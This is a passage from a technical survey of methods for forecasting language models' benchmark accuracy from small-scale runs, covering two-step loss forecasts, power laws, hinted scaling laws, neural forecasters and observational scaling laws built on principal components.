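On ARC-Challenge, the errors in the loss forecast and the accuracy curve compounded. On Social IQa they partly cancelled, so it was partly by luck that it was one of the four successes. The loss forecast for OpenBookQA was accurate but the accuracy curve was poor. On ARC-Easy, the larger error was in the loss forecast.

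Changing the kind of loss improved forecasts for some benchmarks and worsened them for others. When Bhagia and colleagues used loss on C4, a collection of general web text, the forecast error on ARC-Challenge for the smaller target fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the error on MMLU for the larger target rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer would have to choose which loss to use before seeing the large model's scores.

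They also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, but in the ladder experiment it raised the MMLU error to 18.3% for the smaller target and 20.2% for the larger one. There was good reason to expect it to help, since *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on incorrect choices.

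Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking beforehand how much a benchmark's loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, which had the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Among the other nine, the correlation is only about 0.33, so the check may catch a very noisy benchmark but is little help in predicting the error on the rest. They left Winogrande and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, out of their eight main benchmarks because both were noisy. This probably makes the overall results look somewhat better than they would on an arbitrary set of benchmarks.

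How well a ladder can forecast a score also depends on the question format. In these tests, the model's answer is the option whose text has the lowest loss. Many published MMLU scores instead come from showing the model all the options and asking for a letter, which models can't do reliably until they have several billion parameters. A ladder that stops at 1.3 billion parameters therefore gives little basis for forecasting those scores.

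The researchers later used the same ladder for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and the small runs used 0.45% as much compute as the target model. The absolute errors were larger this time, but again tended to be smaller on the less noisy benchmarks.

### Averages over many tasks

Forecasting an average can be easier, because misses on different tasks partly cancel. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks, meaning the share of answers that are wrong. They chose tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. Their version of the second curve is

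error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on general web text and ε is the error rate that the curve approaches at very high loss. Their loss curve takes both compute and tokens per parameter as inputs, so it can also handle small models with unusually long training.

For each of three training datasets, they fitted the curves to six models and forecast the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. That model took about 20 times as much compute to train as the six together. The forecasts had relative errors of 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94%. If the actual error rate were 40%, for example, a relative error of 0.05% would be 0.02 percentage points.

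Scores on single tasks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, the relative error was 26% with one dataset and about 80% with each of the other two. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it was between 14% and 17%. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and around 15% each, the predicted average would typically be off by about 4%, so the 0.05% result probably involved some luck.

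The forecast also depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues fitted the error-rate curve without the largest model, the relative error for the first dataset rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Loss was easier to extrapolate. They predicted it to within 0.7% for the same target from runs that used less than 1/200 of the target's compute.

A good forecast of the average score can be enough for a developer to decide whether a recipe is worth scaling up, but it doesn't show whether the model will be good at a particular task.

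### GPT-4 and HumanEval

Before these two-step forecasts, OpenAI had already predicted part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval directly from compute. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, describe fitting a curve to models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute:

−mean(ln(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and the mean is over problems. As compute C grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and the pass rates approach 100%.

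This formula can't handle a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. The report plots the result for the third-easiest group, about 25 problems, where the forecast was very close. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

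A forecast of the mean logarithm also differs from a forecast of the benchmark score. If a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 90%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the mean of the natural logarithms is −1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. Converting the mean logarithm to the average pass rate requires knowing how pass rates vary between problems.

OpenAI recorded the forecast before GPT-4 finished training but published it together with the result, so outsiders could not check it in advance. In the report, OpenAI says it plans to register forecasts for more capabilities before future large training runs begin.

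The GPT-4 Technical Report also includes a case in which extrapolation would have failed. In the "hindsight neglect" task, a model reads about someone who took a bet and has to judge whether the decision was right given what the person knew at the time. The correct answer depends on the odds, but the outcome of the bet suggests the opposite answer. Accuracy had fallen as models got larger, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, which did well.

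### A power law for accuracy

A much larger test of one-step forecasting came from Apple in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and proposed a power law for the logarithm of accuracy:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing gives Q = 0. The law assumes a fixed number of training tokens per parameter (20 in the main experiments).

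If α is 0.30, ten times the compute roughly halves −ln Q. A model with Q = 30% has −ln Q = 1.20, and the next three tenfold increases in compute raise Q to 55%, 74% and 86%. A standard logistic curve through the 30% and 55% scores would give 77% and 91% instead of 74% and 86%. The power law also produces an S-shaped curve when Q is plotted against log C, but this curve is steepest at Q = 1/e, or about 37%, and approaches the ceiling more slowly than the logistic curve.

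Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to training runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding scores less than 5 points above random guessing. They then tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks. The error was smallest on SciQ, a science test, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. On HumanEval it was 1.7 points.

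Krajewski and colleagues also compared the power law with two-step forecasts on their own models. The power law missed by 1.5 points on average, and a two-step method with a sigmoid missed by 4.7. A more flexible one-step curve, a power law with a bend, fitted the smaller models better but missed the larger ones by 2.0 points. The researchers attribute the weaker two-step results to errors in the predicted loss that grow when the accuracy curve is applied.

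In the ladder experiment, by contrast, the two-step method did better. Bhagia and colleagues missed by more than 30 points on average when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and training tokens, and by about 4 with their two-step method. They used a different formula from Apple's and extrapolated much further, by factors of about 80 and 200 instead of 6.7. The Apple results are good evidence for the power law over a short distance, but they don't show that it would beat a two-step method for a model with 100 times the compute.

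Few released models keep to 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 2 7B, for example, had about 290. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues replace compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This formula has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, except that it omits the constant E for unavoidable loss because the Apple researchers assume accuracy can reach 100%. They fitted it to the smaller runs with fewer than 160 tokens per parameter and tested it on all runs above 6 × 10^21 FLOP or with 160 tokens per parameter. The average error was 1.8 points, about twice the error on the runs used for fitting.

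Both versions depend on the training data. When the researchers trained models only on C4, the power law still fitted eight benchmarks well, but the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics.

### Forecasts in 2026

It is unclear whether any developer published a benchmark forecast for its own frontier model in 2026. Academic researchers have continued to use the two-step method, mainly for choosing training data. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) predict losses for different data mixtures, then use a sigmoid to convert those losses into accuracy on each of 14 benchmarks. To predict accuracy well, they needed losses on more than 200 sets of text, and they combine these losses into one weighted sum per benchmark.

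Li and colleagues fitted the method on models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose the data mixture for one with 55 billion. Both the 7-billion-parameter model and the larger one were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (150 million and 1.2 billion, respectively). They report up to 3% better benchmark performance than earlier methods, with half the compute spent searching for a mixture. Choosing a mixture is easier than forecasting a score, because an error that affects all mixtures equally doesn't change their ranking.

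## Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Developers can usually forecast a large model's loss more closely than its benchmark scores, as Gadre and colleagues showed. Part of the difference comes from the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a right or wrong answer.

### The probability of the wrong options

In a multiple-choice test, a model's score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, break the calculation into four quantities:

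1. the log-probability that the model gives to the text of the correct answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed
2. the probability itself
3. the correct option's share of the total probability of all the listed options
4. accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise

The probabilities a model gives to the answer options are often tiny, because the model could continue the question with any text. Long answers also tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, so evaluators often adjust for length before comparing the options. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, normalises each option's probability by its number of characters.

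Suppose three models of increasing size answer a question whose correct answer is C, and ignore the adjustment for length.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of C (correct) | 0.20% | 0.60% | 3.00% |
| Probability of A | 0.10% | 0.90% | 1.20% |
| Probability of B | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| Probability of D | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 6.21 | 5.12 | 3.51 |
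| C's share of the four options | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As the models get larger, the loss on the correct answer falls steadily, but the model's choice goes from right to wrong and back to right. Between the small and the medium model, the probability of C, the correct answer, triples, while the probability of A rises ninefold. A forecaster who predicted the probability of C perfectly would still not know that the medium model gets the question wrong.

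Schaeffer and colleagues found similar behaviour in real models. The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as compute grew, probably because larger models assign more probability to any plausible-looking answer. But even when the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones could differ by many orders of magnitude.

One study tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. For the correct option's share of the total probability given to the answer options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and for accuracy the correlations were lower still. The three measures ranked in the same order for most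 combinations of benchmark and model family.

Some of the last drop is unavoidable because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, so it can't follow compute closely even if the average over a thousand questions does. The drop from 90% to 40% is stronger evidence that the wrong options matter, because both quantities vary continuously. The researchers also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the right answer. This score also varies continuously but depends on the wrong options, and it did not restore the lost correlation.

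Even averaged over a whole benchmark, accuracy depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. If the model gives the correct option 40% on every question and each of the three wrong options 20%, its accuracy is 100%. If one wrong option gets 50% instead, accuracy is 0%, although the correct option still gets 40%. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest trying this but leave open how much it would help.

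A measure that includes the wrong answers is closer to accuracy but harder to extrapolate from small runs. This may be why the MMLU forecasts in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder experiment were much worse when the loss took the wrong answers into account.

### How often the curves are irregular

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how many tasks have a predictable curve at all. They went back to the study by Gadre and colleagues, who had forecast an average over 17 selected tasks, and examined 46 of its tasks one by one. They counted a task as predictable if accuracy closely followed

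accuracy = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on held-out text and a, b and c are constants for the task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, passed. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- **Inverse:** accuracy falls as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** accuracy changes direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** accuracy improves, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** accuracy shows no clear relation to loss.
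- **Breakthrough:** accuracy stays low over a long range and then climbs quickly.

Many researchers call a breakthrough of this kind emergence, but the underlying ability may have improved gradually. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right. At 50% per step it solves 0.1% of such problems, at 70% it solves 2.8%, at 90% it solves 35% and at 98% it solves 82%. A model at 50% per step would probably score zero on a test of 200 problems, which would give no sign of the improvement to come.

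The 39% figure depends on which formula is fitted to the scores. Lourie and colleagues note that a sigmoid describes the breakthrough tasks better, so a forecaster who fits sigmoids could fairly count more tasks as regular. Sigmoids help more with describing past results than with forecasting, because a forecaster can't tell from scores at the floor where improvement will begin.

The relation between loss and accuracy also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on the web text in C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same relation between loss and HellaSwag accuracy. When they measured it on source code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models had much higher accuracy at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama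 models looked better with one choice of text and the C4 models with the other. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers its models' loss on code without making them better at conversation.

Even with the same text for measuring loss, two research groups can get different curves for the same benchmark. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with DataDecide, a set of training runs that Magnusson and colleagues published in 2025. Of ten tasks in both studies, they highlight three with different trends:

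- MMLU accuracy rose with better loss in both, but with very different amounts of noise and a different shape.
- CommonsenseQA had a clean curve in DataDecide and a nonmonotonic one in the earlier study, which used fewer answer options per question.
- BoolQ looked trendless in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend was easier to see in the earlier study, which covered a wider range.

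These cases make the 39% less discouraging, since a wider range of models or a different question format can make an irregular task regular. They also mean that a developer can't rely on a curve someone else found for the same benchmark. Lourie and colleagues describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better ways of measuring and fitting may overcome.

One option is to forecast a smoother quantity than accuracy, such as the probability of the correct answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the DataDecide researchers' finding that such measures could predict how 25 training datasets would rank for 1-billion-parameter models, from runs with 0.01% of the compute. Forecasting a benchmark score this way still requires converting the probability into accuracy.

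### Giving small models hints

Another approach is to make the benchmark easier until small models score above zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) do this by giving models help with each problem. The hint level H measures the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.3 it shows the first 30%.
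- **Masking:** the prompt includes the solution with randomly chosen words hidden. At H = 0.3 about 30% of the words are visible.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, has the full solution in its prompt and influences the choice of each token. A higher H gives the teacher more weight.

For most models, accuracy rose smoothly with H, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. The researchers then fitted a single law to all the hint levels and model sizes together:

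accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃))

A is the ceiling, B is the lower end of the sigmoid, and F is a floor below which the predicted accuracy cannot fall. For released model families, parameter count replaces the training compute C.

The law adds the effects of compute and hints inside the sigmoid, so hints can raise a model's predicted score as much as extra compute would. If β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 6, raising H by 0.5 adds 3 to the sum, the same as raising log₁₀ C by 1.5, or using about 32 times as much compute. Small models with hints therefore provide data on the part of the curve that large models reach without hints. To forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark, the researchers put its compute and H = 0 into the fitted law.

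A hint that makes a test easier improves forecasts only if it separates models that all score zero without it. If a hint replaced the model's answer with the correct one on a random 40% of problems, every model that scores 0% alone would score 40%, however close it was to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove more generally that hints can't improve the best possible forecast if the hinted score depends only on H and the unhinted score.

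### How well the hinted forecasts did

The most detailed test used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe on between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, the models below 10^22 FLOP solved only 0.5% to 2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the joint law to models with at most 10^20 FLOP, using logit mixing, and forecast the score of the 10^23 FLOP model. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP to that fit only reduced the error to 12 points.

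The two-step method also failed when the researchers fitted both of its curves to the small models. Those models scored near zero at every level of loss, so the accuracy curve stayed flat and the forecast missed by 16 to 24 points.

A successful hinted forecast required repeated training runs. At most levels of compute, the researchers trained three models that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the initial parameters, and averaged their scores. The average error for the largest model was 3.3 points when the fit included all the seeds for the smaller models, and 10.2 points when it included only the original runs. Logit mixing also needs a stronger teacher model that splits text into the same tokens, which a developer at the frontier may not have.

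Across Delphi and several released model families, van Adrichem and colleagues report a median error of 4.3 points for forecasts that use hints, against 21 for a standard scaling law. Their choice of cases favours hints. The main results include only combinations of family and benchmark in which, without hints, some models score zero and others score above zero. These combinations often provide very little information for fitting an ordinary sigmoid.

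| Model family | AIME (competition mathematics) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | Main results | Appendix only |
| Gemma-3 | Main results | Appendix only |
| Qwen3 | Appendix only | Main results |
| Qwen3.5 | Not run | Main results |

It is unclear whether the 4.3-point median includes the three combinations in the appendix. The forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam also cover only 176 of its 2,500 questions. These questions are text-only, have free-form answers, and are ones a frontier model could solve, so the forecasts don't cover the hardest part of the test.

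The standard curve sometimes failed badly. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, it predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3.0 points. For the released families, that forecast was the average of two others, one based on truncation and one on masking. On Delphi, those two had large errors in opposite directions in extrapolations of more than a factor of ten, so their average was much more accurate than either. The errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

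All these results are backtests, and the researchers chose the form of the joint law after looking at curves that included the largest models. The results are still good evidence that models scoring near zero can differ in ways that help predict later scores.

Accuracy with hints also ranked weak models from different families better than loss did. For seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on the Humanity's Last Exam questions, ranking by loss on the worked solutions was no better than chance, even though loss is a smoother measure than accuracy. Ranking by one truncation-hinted attempt per problem was about as good as ranking by six ordinary attempts.

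### Predicting the curve with a neural network

If accuracy curves come in many shapes, a forecaster can also predict them without a fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's accuracy will change over the rest of its training. They trained the network on data from 144 DataDecide runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks at many points during training.

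The network uses the scores from the first 20% of a new training run to predict the scores over the remaining 80%. It also uses the probabilities that the language model gives to individual words in a sample of text. An average loss would hide differences between those words. Hu and colleagues tested the network on new random seeds, a held-out training dataset, and other model families with up to 12 billion parameters.

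Over the 66 tasks, the mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss into accuracy. The gain varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Always predicting the task's average score | Logistic curve | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

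On BoolQ, even the network did only slightly better than predicting the same score every time. The small error on MMLU is also less impressive than it looks, since the simple average was off by only 3.9 points.

Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve the true loss at each later point, an advantage because a real forecaster would have to predict it. But they fitted one curve per task to all the training runs, so the curve could not adjust to a new run's early scores as the network could. A version of the network that used only past scores, not loss, achieved about 90% of the improvement. So most of the gain came from combining a flexible method with the run's own early scores, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

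The network is useful for deciding whether to continue a run. Given the first 20% of two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. Its 80% prediction intervals contained the actual score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. But a developer has to start a run before using the network, and finishing the run takes only four times as much compute as the first 20%. The tests also cover only classification tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would predict scores on benchmarks like GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution.

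### Comparing models by loss

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) still describes forecasts of scores on individual tasks as unreliable. It cites the 39% figure and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. This assessment predates the results on hints, but those results cover too few model families to overturn it.

One suggestion is that a developer who only needs to compare two designs should compare their loss instead of forecasting their accuracy. If the training data stays the same, models with the same loss tend to have the same accuracy, even if they differ in size or architecture. The developer can then choose the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, without having to predict its score. Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked this on two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models.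 When they plotted accuracy against loss on ARC-Easy and several other tasks, both versions followed the same curve. The rule may have exceptions, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2023 study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on other tasks.

Loss is also hard to forecast from very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that are chosen before training. When they used the best of only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model about eight times as large as the biggest one in the fit. Beyond that range, laws fitted to separate samples of runs gave increasingly different predictions, mainly because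 their estimates of the unavoidable loss E differed widely. These errors would carry over into an accuracy forecast based on poorly tuned small runs.

The relationship between loss and accuracy doesn't hold when the training data changes, as the comparison of C4 and RedPajama showed. A developer can hold the data fixed while testing a new architecture, but an outsider comparing models from different companies can't, and usually doesn't know what data the companies used.

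## Observational scaling laws

A model's benchmark scores are often public even when its training recipe is not. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in May 2024, use these scores instead of training compute. They condense a model's results on common benchmarks into a few capability numbers and put those numbers into a sigmoid that predicts the score on another task. A single formula can then cover many model families.

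The hypothesis is that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. If so, two models with the same capability numbers should get the same score on a new task, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

### The equations

Write C for a model's training compute, S for its list of capability numbers and Y for its accuracy on the task to forecast. For a model in family f, the hypothesis consists of three approximate relations:

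Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ·S

S ≈ θ_f log₁₀ C + ν_f

logit(Y) ≈ β·S + α

Bᵢ is the model's score on an ordinary benchmark i. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The weights γᵢ, β and α are the same for all models, and only θ_f and ν_f depend on the family. θ_f is the family's efficiency, the amount each capability number changes with ten times the compute, and ν_f sets its starting level. (Ruan and colleagues write the equations for error rates instead of accuracies, which changes only some constants and signs.)

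Substituting the equation for S into the last one gives

logit(Y) ≈ (β·θ_f) log₁₀ C + (β·ν_f + α)

This is the ordinary sigmoid in compute, with a separate slope and intercept for each family. If the model already exists, the forecaster can calculate S from its benchmark scores, without using compute, and then apply the equation for logit(Y).

### From a table of scores to three numbers

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande, GSM8K, XWinograd, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They took most scores from public leaderboards that test every model the same way, and ran many of the missing tests themselves.

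Less than 1% of the table was still empty, including the HumanEval scores for the four Falcon models and the ARC-Challenge scores for the two Llama 3 models. The researchers first filled each gap with the benchmark's average score, then repeatedly replaced those values with estimates based on the main pattern in the table until the estimates stopped changing.

They then subtracted each benchmark's average and applied principal component analysis (PCA). A principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. PCA chooses the weights of the first component, PC-1, so that the sum varies as much as possible between models, under the constraint that the squares of the weights add up to 1. PC-2 captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

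PC-1 explains nearly 80% of the variance in the table, and the first three components together explain about 97%. Their weights are:

| Benchmark | PC-1 | PC-2 | PC-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
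| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

PC-1, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability, has only positive weights, so a model that scores higher on every benchmark has a higher PC-1. PC-2, which they call reasoning, is high for models whose mathematics and coding scores are good relative to their commonsense scores. PC-3 mostly reflects programming.

These names are interpretations of the weights, and the weights depend on which benchmarks are in the table. The weights also depend on how much each benchmark's scores vary, because the researchers did not rescale the benchmarks to have equal spread. TruthfulQA scores range only from about 32% to 60%, which helps explain the benchmark's small weight in PC-1.

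Kearns objects that PC-1 is largely a proxy for model size, and that PCA ignores measurement error, so the components can overfit the benchmarks in the table. The first objection matters less for forecasting than for deciding what a benchmark measures, since a good proxy for size that worked across model families would still be useful. Measurement error matters more for forecasting, because noise in the input scores carries over into the forecast.

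### Compute and capability within a family

Ruan and colleagues checked the link between compute and capability by plotting PC-1 against log compute for 12 families. A straight line accounted for at least 94% of the variation in each. The lines themselves differed a lot:

| Family | Models in the list | Gain in PC-1 from ten times the compute | PC-1 on the line at 10^23 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
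| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Falcon | 4 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| BLOOM | 5 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| CodeLlama | 4 | 0.58 | −0.13 |

A nearly perfect linear fit to three Llama 2 models is weak evidence of a linear trend, because a line has two free parameters and larger models usually score higher. The fit to the eight OPT models is stronger evidence, since a line accounts for 98% of the variation among them.

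PC-1 also follows compute more closely than some individual benchmarks do. Within a model family, a line explains on average 97% of the variation in PC-1 and 71% of the variation in MMLU scores. Because PC-1 combines several benchmarks, it can reflect progress on HellaSwag while MMLU scores are still at chance level.

A straight line can't describe accuracies over the whole range, since they level off at a floor and a ceiling. PC-1 rises by only 0.13 for each tenfold increase in compute in the OPT family, against 0.52 for Llama 2. OPT models stay near the floor on MMLU and HumanEval, so the benchmarks, rather than the training recipes, probably explain part of this gap. The recipes also contribute, since Llama 2 7B scores 17 points higher on MMLU than OPT-66B, which took a similar amount of compute.

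The other components vary less regularly with compute. A line explains 97% of the variation in PC-2 for Llama 2, but only 8% for Qwen1.5 and almost none for Falcon. The fitted lines for Qwen1.5 and Falcon are nearly flat, so the low percentages may only mean that these families' balance of skills did not change with size. PC-2 moves in opposite directions in Pythia and Llama 2 as compute grows. Larger Pythia models gained mostly on commonsense tests, while larger Llama 2 models gained more on knowledge and programming.

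### From components to a forecast

For each new task, the researchers fit this curve to the models they have already tested on it:

Y = (1 − h) + h·σ(β₁PC-1 + β₂PC-2 + β₃PC-3 + α)

The fit has five adjustable numbers: three weights, α and h. It restricts h to between 0.8 and 1, so the floor, 1 − h, can be at most 20%. In most experiments the best value of h was 1, which puts the floor at zero.

Since each component is a weighted sum of scores, the whole expression inside the sigmoid is too. A forecaster can therefore multiply out the weights and write the forecast directly in terms of benchmark scores. For AgentBench, the collection of agent tasks, the formula inside the sigmoid is

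2.34 MMLU + 0.82 ARC-Challenge + 0.32 HellaSwag + 0.54 Winogrande + 0.60 TruthfulQA − 0.42 GSM8K + 2.63 HumanEval − 6.37

with each score between 0 and 1. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 0.864 on MMLU and 0.872 on HumanEval. With its other listed scores and an assumed 0.90 on GSM8K, the sum is about −0.51. With h = 0.99, the forecast is about 38%.

### Equivalent compute

The sum inside the sigmoid, P, has no natural unit. Ruan and colleagues convert it into the training compute that a reference family would need to get the same forecast. They fit a line to the members of the reference family,

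P = w log₁₀ C + b

and solve it for compute:

log₁₀ C_equivalent = (P − b)/w

Suppose the reference family is Llama 2 and its line gives P = −1 at 10^23 FLOP and P = +1 at 10^24. Then w = 2 and b = −47. If another model has P = 0.5 and h = 1, its forecast score is σ(0.5), or 62%. Its equivalent compute is 10^(47.5/2) = 10^23.75, or about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If its developer used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, its training recipe was about 2.8 times as efficient as Llama 2's on this task.

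The conversion makes the curves easier to read but doesn't change the forecast, because it only relabels P. It also gives a different result for each task. A coding model might match a large Llama 2 model on a task where HumanEval has a high weight, but only a much smaller one on a task that depends on common sense.

### Backtests on tasks called emergent

In their main backtest, Ruan and colleagues used tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Wei and colleagues had described these tasks as emergent in 2022, but Ruan's team suspected that the jumps in scores only looked sudden because earlier studies had tested very few models.

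Their fitted curves support this. The table shows where each curve reaches 50% and how much more equivalent compute it takes to go from 10% to 90%, with Llama 2 as the reference family.

| Task | Equivalent compute for 50% | Increase from 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unscrambling words | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | about 160-fold |
| Questions in Persian | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | about 80-fold |
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | about 6-fold |
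| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | about 95-fold |

A study whose models are each ten times larger than the last could miss almost the entire rise in subtraction scores. If a study includes models from many families, some are likely to fall in the steep part of that rise.

The default split put the 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP in the fitting set and the other 30 in the test set. Mistral 7B and Mixtral, whose compute is unknown, were in the test set. The plots for the emergent tasks omit three families of coding models, so the split for those tasks probably had somewhat fewer models. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers lowered the cutoff to 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which left about 30 models for fitting. They also removed GSM8K from the input benchmarks because it contains arithmetic.

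They tried between one and four components and compared them with a single sigmoid in training compute. These are the errors on the stronger models, converted from mean squared errors to root-mean-square errors in percentage points:

| Task | Compute only | 1 component | 2 components | 3 components | 4 components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unscrambling words | 11.4 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
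| Questions in Persian | 9.7 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33.2 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 11.0 | 17.6 |

Predictions from three principal components had less than half the error of the compute baseline on all four tasks, but predictions from PC-1 alone had more error than the baseline on two of them. PC-1 explains most of the variation in the input benchmarks, but it isn't always enough to predict a new task. For subtraction, nearly all of the improvement came from adding PC-3, which explains only a small part of that variation.

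Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because that number gave the best results in most of their experiments, so the choice drew on the same test models they used to measure the error. The errors in the table's three-component column are therefore probably a little too low. The researchers published their formulas before later models were released to guard against this kind of overfitting.

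The formula for subtraction is a good reason for caution because its forecast is very sensitive to noise in one input score. Its largest weight, 34.3, is on XWinograd, a multilingual commonsense test with no obvious connection to subtraction. An XWinograd score 3 points higher adds 1.03 to the logit, which raises a forecast of 50% to 74%. Kearns's point about measurement error would lead one to expect this kind of problem, though the weight may still help to separate model families in this dataset.

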